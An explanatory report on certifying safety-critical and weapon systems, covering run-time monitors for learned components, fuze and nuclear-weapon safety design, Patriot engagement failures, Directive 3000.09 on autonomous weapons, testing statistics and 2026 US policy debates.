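Supporters regard run-time assurance as the most practical way to get learned components approved, because authorities already know how to certify the parts that safety depends on. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, argue that it could allow useful functions that authorities would otherwise never accept. In one of their examples, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight has a verified backup, and the pilot can still disconnect both. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the architecture to keep this from affecting safety.

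The method also makes retraining easier, because a safety proof that holds for any network also holds for a new version. AFRL reports that its team could update agents on the X-62A and fly them again within hours without raising new airworthiness questions. Outside a test programme, this freedom is limited by how often a new version triggers the backup. If it does so ten times as often, and the backup fails on the same fraction of occasions, accidents become ten times as likely. An assessor should therefore set a maximum rate of backup interventions and require developers to show that each new version stays below it.

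*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) is more cautious and treats monitors as a complement to testing and verification. This is the safer view for most applications, because a monitor covers only the hazards that someone thought to measure. For example, the X-62A's 200 limits protect the jet, but checking them would not reveal that an agent is intercepting the wrong aircraft.

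### Where a monitor cannot help

The argument works when engineers can measure the danger with trustworthy sensors and the vehicle can reach a safe state in time. Altitude, speed, g-force and distance from mapped terrain meet the first condition, but the contents of an image often do not. If a neural network processing camera images misclassifies a white lorry as sky, and the braking monitor gets its distances from the same network, the monitor will not detect the lorry or apply the brakes.

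A second copy of the network would probably make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. It builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design that applies the Simplex idea to perception. A radar with conventional software could detect the lorry without recognising it, but it might also trigger braking for a road sign or a bridge. Telling these apart from a lorry was one of the reasons for using a network. Reducing these false alarms requires the monitor to interpret more of the scene, which makes it harder to verify.

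Other systems have no state that is always safe. A car can usually stop safely, but not in a tunnel or on a level crossing. An airliner short of fuel in fog has to land, so its backup must be able to land it. One of F3269's examples, a German cargo drone, ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, which is acceptable only because its route avoids populated places. A decision to attack may have no safe fallback, since holding fire can also lead to deaths.

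## Certifying rule-based weapon controls: arming, firing and automatic air defence

A bomb in storage or under a wing is safe as long as it does not go off. Engineers can therefore design its arming controls much as they design a reactor trip, so that most failures leave the weapon inert. Automatic air-defence systems also follow written rules, but holding fire can be dangerous.

### Fuzes

A fuze detonates a munition at the intended moment and keeps it from detonating earlier. In a typical artillery shell, a barrier separates a small, sensitive detonator from the main explosive, and two locks hold the barrier in place. When the gun fires, the sudden acceleration, called setback, releases the first lock. Grooves in the barrel make the shell spin, which releases the second. A shell that falls off a lorry gets a sharp knock but does not spin, so the second lock still holds the barrier in place.

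The American fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical effects, at least one of which must occur only after launch has begun. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, dates the requirement for two effects to the Second World War. Earlier fuzes mostly relied on a single mechanism and were prone to going off accidentally.

The limits in *MIL-STD-1316E*, which Redington also gives in describing current practice, vary with the stage of launch:

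| Stage | Arming too early | Exploding too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until the shell leaves the barrel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From the barrel to a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

To show the first limit by testing complete fuzes, the Army would need 3 million trials without a failure. Two independent locks reduce the number of trials needed. If rough handling defeats each lock once in 1,000 times, it defeats both once in a million, and 3,000 trials of each lock can support the 1 in 1,000 rate. Engineers also test one safety feature with the other missing. Janow's *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)* describes an unusual design that the board accepted partly because, when engineers left out the setback lock, a small tab still held the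 barrier through jolting and tumbling.

The board does not accept velocity and acceleration as different effects, because a single push produces both. It also prefers physical effects to events inside the munition, such as a "good guidance" signal from the munition's computer.

The board gives software almost no credit. Under its guidance, according to Redington, analysts put the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic at around 100 per cent. Suppose that a program controls the trigger, and that two mechanical locks each fail once in 1,000 times. The chance of an unwanted explosion is then

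1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

This just meets the limit, so the analysts can leave the program's inner workings out of the fault tree. If the program replaced one of the locks, the result would be 10⁻³, a thousand times too high. Janow therefore advises designers to limit safety-critical software. A missile's guidance computer may pass raw accelerometer readings to the fuze, but if it processes them first, developers have to certify the guidance computer too, which is expensive.

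Newer fuzes use electronic logic for arming. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) presented a draft of the standard's current edition that required this logic to be used only for arming. The draft also required at least two separate logic devices in many fuzes without a physical barrier. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) lists a new paragraph on logic devices first among the significant changes in the final edition.

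### Nuclear weapons

In the early 1950s, American crews kept a bomb's nuclear material separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, manufacturers sealed the material inside, and safety came to depend on switches. In January 1961, a B-52 carrying two bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, one bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three. Only a switch still set to "safe" kept the firing signal from the explosives. On many weapons, an electrical signal from the aircraft operated this type of switch, and damaged wiring could supply the same signal.

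In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion that still apply in essentially the same form:

- In normal storage and operation, one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions such as a crash or a fire, one in a million per accident.

Walske also required the chance of a nuclear explosion to be below one in a million if the conventional explosive went off at a single point, as it might in a crash.

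Earlier figures often did not specify whether they applied to one weapon or all of them, or to one year or a lifetime. Fixing the unit makes the combined risk for many weapons easy to calculate. If 10,000 weapons were exactly at the first limit, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion among them in normal conditions would be 1 in 100,000 over their lifetimes. Both limits apply only before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, so they do not cover whether an order to use it was right, which remains a human decision.

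Accident records could not show that weapons met these limits. Even 30 accidents without a nuclear explosion would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of an explosion in any one accident is below about 1 in 10. Safety engineers at Sandia, the laboratory where Weaver works, therefore studied how parts behave in accidents. They found that in a fire, circuit boards could melt and make new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They filled a room with burnt circuit boards to convince managers and visiting officials of the danger.

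Engineers put the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. Arming signals can pass only through a strong link, a mechanical switch that responds to one complicated pattern. Engineers choose a pattern that neither normal use nor an accident is likely to produce, and the weapon does not store it. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently in the safe position.

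No barrier can survive every fire, so the weapon also contains a weak link, a part it needs to detonate. Heat destroys the weak link well before the barrier or the strong link gives way. The safety claim depends on this order of failure, which engineers can check with models and heat tests without predicting the exact accident. No program has to make a correct decision for the weapon to stay safe. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes strong links as tiny mechanisms that workers assemble by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

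Designers combine several sets of barriers and links. Three sets that each fail once in 1,000 times would together fail once in a billion, if the failures are independent. Weaver argues that a properly built design meets the criteria in any type of accident, but acknowledges that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs. The claim of independence most needs outside scrutiny. According to a presentation by Sandia National Laboratories, the people who assess the designs have separate funding and managers.

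The change took decades. In 1990 only half of the stockpile had the new features, partly because refitting weapons was expensive. Military officers had also long objected that any added safety switch might stop a weapon from working when they wanted it to.

### MIL-STD-882E and the safety boards

*MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, requires engineers to list a system's hazards and rank each by severity and probability. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill one person or cause a loss of $10 million. The lowest probability rank for a hazard that still exists, "improbable", generally means less than one in a million. A hazard that is both catastrophic and improbable still counts as a medium risk, which a designated official must formally accept. The standard thus makes someone responsible for the remaining risk, whereas aviation rules set a limit that every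 design must meet.

Developers should remove a hazard by design if they can. If they can't, they should reduce it by changing the design, then by adding safety devices, then warnings, and only then by relying on training and procedures.

As in civil aviation, software gets a grade instead of a failure rate. According to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, engineers combine the severity of the harm with the degree of control the software has. The result is an index from 1 to 5 that determines how thoroughly they must check it:

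| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, with no time for anything to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts alone, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives a command that a person or another device must complete | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Supplies information for decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

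At index 1, developers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor tests. Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives guidance on how to do this work.

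The standard counts any unintentional death as a mishap, so shooting down a friendly aircraft is one. In September 2023 the Pentagon amended the standard as part of its plan to reduce harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group then found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition was possible.

Safety boards review the evidence. The Army's fuze board is an independent panel with specialists in software, electronics, explosives, human factors and bomb disposal. It must certify a fuze before initial production and again before troops receive it. Each certificate covers one configuration in one application, so a fuze approved for one shell needs a new review before the Army uses it in another. The Navy and Air Force have their own boards, and all three boards meet jointly when the services share a munition. Redington stresses that board members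 need to know exactly how a fuze works, so a supplier cannot keep the design secret from them.

The fuze boards examine the period from production until the munition is a safe distance from its crew. They do not judge whether the munition is heading for the right target.

### Weapons that can fire automatically

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun on warships with its own radar. It can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without an order for each one. Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, and its crew can set rules in advance for when it fires automatically. Patriot is land-based, and each battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers.

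These systems exist because a missile may leave people too little time to decide. Both naval systems have been involved in shooting down the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards them. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both crew members ejected safely.

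In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on 35 years as an Army psychologist to describe Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else to hit at that altitude, but Patriot works in lower, busier airspace.

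Under MIL-STD-882E, automatic mode would have index 1 even if the operator had time to intervene. Because a person has to complete the command in semi-automatic mode, that mode might qualify for index 2, which does not require code analysis. But Hawley warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. An assessor should therefore accept the lower index only if trials show that operators refuse wrong engagements.

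### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area had not fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

After detecting a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next and searched only a small region there, called the range gate. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the computer in effect multiplied it by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short, which made each tenth of a second too small by about 0.0000000954 seconds. In 100 hours there are 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the error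 was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

At about 2,000 metres per second, the speed implied by GAO's figures, a Scud travels 687 metres in that time.

| Hours of running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half its size, which took about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

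The Army's engineers had designed Patriot mainly for use against aircraft, and expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. On 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The shift grows steadily with time, so the Army could have calculated the 20-hour limit by simple proportion, but it did not. It released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how many hours that meant. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

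The battery might have missed even with an accurate clock, since analysts dispute how well Patriot performed against Scuds in that war. The clock error was an ordinary design fault, like the one in the Boeing 787's counter. An analysis of rounding errors or a 100-hour test could have revealed it, and new code fixed it.

### Friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, followed the rules for self-defence, and fired. Both men in the Tornado died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British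 inquiry, which identified several contributory factors:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. They were so broad that the Tornado's descent met them.
- The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio challenge with a code, was not working. The likeliest cause was a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit.
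- The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
- Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and not to recognise false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement, aircraft routes and instructions for flying without IFF. It did not report that the computer had failed to follow its programmed criteria. The Cove, an Australian Army website, concluded that "automatic systems will work within the parameters given to them".

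The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. According to Hawley, commanders had responded to the first accident by keeping the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired at once. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

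The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three main shortcomings. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy missiles.

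Two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 1 in 20,000. But real missiles were so rare that the system engaged only 11 targets, and two of those were friendly aircraft. A classifier can therefore identify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of its engagements.

The Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it judged that eight of the nine engagements had succeeded and the ninth probably had. It recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that the crews lacked training but doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably, because they must stay alert through long uneventful periods. After the second accident, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so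 the restriction largely removed Patriot from combat.

### Why identification is harder to certify than arming

Patriot's classification program could be deterministic and follow its criteria exactly but still misidentify the Tornado, because the criteria were wrong for the aircraft and missiles actually present.

Designers of arming controls can choose the signal that releases a weapon. A fuze responds to effects that a launch produces and ordinary handling does not, and a strong link responds to a pattern invented for the purpose. Engineers can then drop, shake, heat and crush the device to see whether anything else has the same effect as the signal. The requirement covers only the device and a limited set of physical conditions. An air-defence system has to deal with conditions its designers don't control, such as how a friendly aircraft descends, which missiles an enemy buys and what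 interference reaches the radar.

IFF adds a signal that designers do choose, and a correct coded reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. But a missing reply may mean an enemy, a failed power supply or a code that nobody loaded. Unlike damage to a strong link, which leaves a nuclear weapon safe, the failure of the Tornado's IFF made the aircraft more likely to be attacked.

The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria would probably have saved the Tornado, but they might have let through a missile that intelligence officers did not know about. Such criteria would also need to be revalidated for each new war and whenever the enemy acquired a new missile.

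Testing cannot easily settle the matter either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system wrongly engages fewer than one friendly flight in a million, testers would need 3 million representative flights without a wrong engagement, about 73 times as many flights as in the 2003 war. Testers could simulate most of these flights, but the result would depend on how often the simulated aircraft had broken IFF equipment and how often the simulated batteries had missing codes or false radar tracks. An assessor should ask to see tests that combine these faults, with crews who do not know which tracks are false.

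## Certifying a weapon that selects its own targets

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

American policy classifies weapons by who chooses the target, regardless of how the software works. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

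A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. If an officer sees eight tanks on a ridge and sends a missile that guides itself to them, the missile is semi-autonomous, even if a neural network steers it for the last kilometre. If the officer sends the same missile to search a valley for any tank of that model, it is autonomous. Patriot's automatic mode also fits the definition of autonomous, although engineers wrote its rules by hand. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if its operators can intervene and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The directive does not cover mines.

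Some people want to define autonomous weapons differently. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike. A bill in the U.S. Congress would cover any weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. Because of the "or", a weapon that only identifies possible targets and leaves the choice to an operator could count as autonomous. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions.

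### A specification made of judgements

To verify a weapon's choice of targets, engineers need a written requirement for it. The law of war supplies two rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

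Both rules call for judgement. A soldier is a lawful target while fighting but not after surrendering or when too badly wounded to fight. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard livestock may look like a fighter. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the advantage of destroying a tank depends on whether it is blocking an advance or has run out of fuel. The commander may know this, but a camera image may not show it. Two experienced lawyers could reasonably disagree about the same attack, so developers would have no reliable label to train or test a network with.

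Developers can avoid part of the problem by leaving these judgements to the commander and giving the weapon a narrower requirement. A commander might decide that any air-defence radar transmitting from a certain stretch of desert in the next 30 minutes is a lawful target, and that no civilians are close enough to be at risk. The weapon then has to recognise the radar's signal and stay within the area and the time limit, all of which engineers can test. Directive 3000.09 likewise requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intent.

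The commander's judgement can still go out of date; for example, a family might drive up to the radar in the twentieth minute. An assessor should find out how long the commander's information about an area normally stays accurate, and check that the weapon's time limit is shorter.

The directive's definition of an unintended engagement also depends on the commander's intention. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, as well as unacceptable harm to others nearby. Testers can apply this definition only if someone records the commander's intention before each trial. The directive sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements, but asks developers to reduce them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and has a senior official oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Civil aviation applies one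 published limit to every catastrophic failure condition.

### An operating domain that the enemy changes

Rain and fog do not adapt to defeat a runway detector, but an enemy will look for whatever defeats a target recogniser and then use it as often as possible. This makes an average error rate misleading. Suppose that a recogniser makes a mistake on 1 object in 1,000 in ordinary conditions, but on half of all objects under one unusual pattern of camouflage netting. If that pattern appears in 1 test in 1,000, the average error rate is

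0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0015

That looks only slightly worse than the ordinary error rate. Once the enemy discovers the weakness and puts the netting everywhere, the error rate is 50 per cent. The enemy might also paint ammunition lorries to look like ambulances. This is illegal, but if the developers respond by training the network to discount ambulance markings, real ambulances will be in danger.

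The directive includes jamming, decoys, other enemy countermeasures and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible causes of failure. Developers must therefore include a wrong engagement in their figures even if the enemy provoked it. The rules for automatic landing limit the risk when one condition is at its worst, and a weapon needs a similar limit for when the enemy chooses the condition. A team that plays the enemy can find weaknesses, but developers cannot derive an error rate from its failure to find more, because a real enemy may think of attacks the team missed.

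### How many trials

Suppose a weapon is allowed to mistake fewer than 1 in 1,000 protected objects, such as civilian vehicles, for targets. The formula for failure-free testing gives about 3,000 trials without an error to show this with 95 per cent confidence. If one trial produces an error, the total required rises to about 4,700.

Those trials support the claim only for the mixture of conditions the testers used. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three enemy countermeasures make 60 combinations. If testers spread 3,000 trials evenly, each combination gets 50. Fifty trials without an error show only that the error rate for that combination is below about 1 in 17. To support the original claim for every combination, testers need 3,000 trials in each, or 180,000 in total.

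Even then, some combinations might pass by luck. If the true error rate were exactly at the limit in all 60, about three would pass on average. To be 95 per cent confident about all 60 together, testers need about 7,100 trials in each.

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Trials without an error |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 error in 1,000 across a fixed mixture of conditions | 3,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 in each of 60 combinations, taken separately | 180,000 |
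| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 in all 60 combinations at once | 425,000 |

At 20 live trials a day, each a fresh encounter, 180,000 trials would take about 25 years. The developers would therefore have to simulate most of the trials and show that simulated camouflage fools the network about as often as real camouflage does. They may not have the enemy's equipment to make that comparison.

A simpler sensor can reduce the amount of testing. Snow and foliage affect a weapon that homes on radar transmissions much less than one that uses a camera. If engineers can show from physics that terrain and weather make no difference to the radar-homing weapon, testers can treat the 20 combinations of terrain and weather as one and vary only the three countermeasures, which takes 9,000 trials.

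### When most objects are not targets

Suppose a recogniser detects 99 per cent of lawful targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other objects. It searches an area containing 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. It detects 99 of the targets and raises 99 false alarms on the other 9,900 objects, so half of its 198 detections are wrong.

The share of wrong detections depends heavily on where the commander uses the weapon:

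| Lawful targets among all objects | Wrong detections with 1% false alarms | Wrong detections with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% |

The right-hand column is for a weapon with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the limit that took 180,000 trials to establish. Where 1 object in 100 is a target, 9 per cent of that weapon's attacks would still be wrong. Reducing that to 1 attack in 1,000 would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. Testers would then need 300,000 trials in each combination of conditions, or 18 million in all.

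The same arithmetic applies to human gunners, and applied to Patriot in 2003. An approval should therefore state the minimum proportion of targets among the objects the weapon will encounter, just as an aircraft's approval states the conditions in which it may land. A recogniser that is acceptable against a fleet on the open sea may be unacceptable near a fishing port, where a smaller proportion of the vessels are targets.

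### Breaking off an attack

Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as the commander intended must terminate it or request further input from an operator. For many attacks, breaking off is a good safe state. A missile sent to destroy a parked aircraft can fly into empty ground, which loses the missile and the chance to hit the aircraft. But if a ship's gun stops firing at an incoming missile because it cannot positively identify the target, the crew may die.

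Asking an operator does not always work either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that these weapons are expected to have an advantage because they could operate where communications are poor or jammed. A weapon cannot contact an operator in those places, so testers should treat its behaviour without a link as its normal behaviour.

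A run-time monitor can check the weapon's position and the time, and disarm the weapon if either is outside the commander's limits, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. The position check also needs protection from false satellite navigation signals, which an enemy may well transmit.

### Control of frequent updates

If the enemy changes its camouflage every month, the developers may have to retrain the recogniser every month. An authority can insist on full verification before each release for a passenger aircraft, but in a war, waiting for verification can also kill people, because the old version may mistake tractors for tanks.

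The directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before the weapon is fielded, its developers must show that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough. Testers must then check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. They must also characterise any new operating state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

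These terms suit mode logic better than neural networks. Retraining can change which objects a network recognises without adding a mode such as "search" or "attack". The Congressional Research Service treats machine learning as an example of a change to the operating state that requires new tests, but a programme office under time pressure might read the rule differently. To prevent this dispute, an approval should state which tests every retrained version must pass, how many of the old version's correct answers it may lose, and who can withdraw the approval. If testers cannot run 180,000 trials each month, the commander can restrict the new version to the conditions they have covered.

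### How Directive 3000.09 works

Section 3 of the directive requires verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests, for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and test resistance to cyberattack. After the first operational tests, the armed service that owns the weapon must monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings require further testing. The directive relies on MIL-STD-882E for system safety.

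Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Before development, they check that the design allows human judgement, limits the risk to non-targets and has a credible test plan. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and the controls, including whether operators can readily understand them.

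The table applies the rules to some invented weapons:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes on a ship chosen by an operator | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | No | Defends people against sudden or massed attack by engaging materiel |
| The same gun on an uncrewed ship | No | Defends a deployed uncrewed vessel by engaging materiel |
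| Jammer that chooses which enemy drones to disable | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic and used only against materiel |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Yes | Selects targets in an attack |
| Unsupervised gun that fires at people who cross a line | Yes | Selects people |

Exempt weapons still have to go through the tests in Section 3. "Materiel" means equipment, which often has people in it. A supervised battery that defends a base, as Patriot does, would probably be exempt, yet Patriot's mistakes in 2003 killed three people. The exemption reflects how urgent such a defence is, and does not show that the weapon identifies targets reliably.

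A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, the level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but does not have to control it by hand. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, that a person selects each target or specific group of targets,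 the directive's text does not support the claim. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that work without a person making that selection, and it permits them after review.

The directive is a good list of subjects for a certifier to cover, but it gives little guidance on how much evidence is enough. One programme could report "rigorous" testing after 300 trials and another after 300,000.

### American policy in 2026

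The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also requires a yearly review, so anyone working from the 2023 text should check whether a newer version is in force. By law, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. Congress must also receive notice of any waiver, and a yearly report until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

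NSPM-11 calls for faster adoption of AI together with rigorous testing, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security uses. It also calls for robust AI, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testing can't establish this in general, because there is no limit to the conditions outside the intended ones. Developers could more realistically show that a weapon detects when it is outside its intended conditions and breaks off its attack.

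Congress has been working on its own rules in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It largely endorses the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons, but would write the senior review into law and specify criteria for testing. Weapons would need a means of stopping an engagement, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would be valuable evidence because a near miss reveals a weakness before it kills anyone. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion. A summary from the House Armed Services Committee lists a section on updating the policy for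 autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, drawing on its own bill and the one the House had passed in July. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on regional test hubs, an alternative testing route for certain programmes, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), also published on 8 December, indicates in its title that the two chambers had not settled everything. The June provisions are binding only if they are in the version that becomes law.

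New rules also need people to check compliance. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major weapons and judges whether the tests were realistic. It is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an outside authority because it is separate from the programmes that buy the weapons. Liang reported that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate bill would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. A certifier who receives a test report should find out how much of it the office had the staff to examine.

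### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon asked AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence but considered today's leading models "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

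The government argues that elected leaders and military commanders, not suppliers, should choose among the lawful uses of a weapon. NSPM-11 therefore requires that no company be able to disable or materially alter a system that troops depend on without the government's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that people largely see the memo's clause on ending contracts as a response to the dispute. Amodei's claim about reliability is a separate matter, and trials could test it for a given weapon and setting. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

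### Weapon reviews and British policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires countries that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed review before fielding.

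Lawyers can review a rifle without knowing where each soldier will aim it, but they have to review how an autonomous weapon selects targets, because its software partly determines the target. To judge whether the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, they need its error rates in each setting and the proportion of targets there. A single figure of 99 per cent accuracy would not be enough, as the earlier calculation showed. The directive also requires legal review of modifications, so the lawyers and engineers should agree in advance which kinds of retraining count as modifications.

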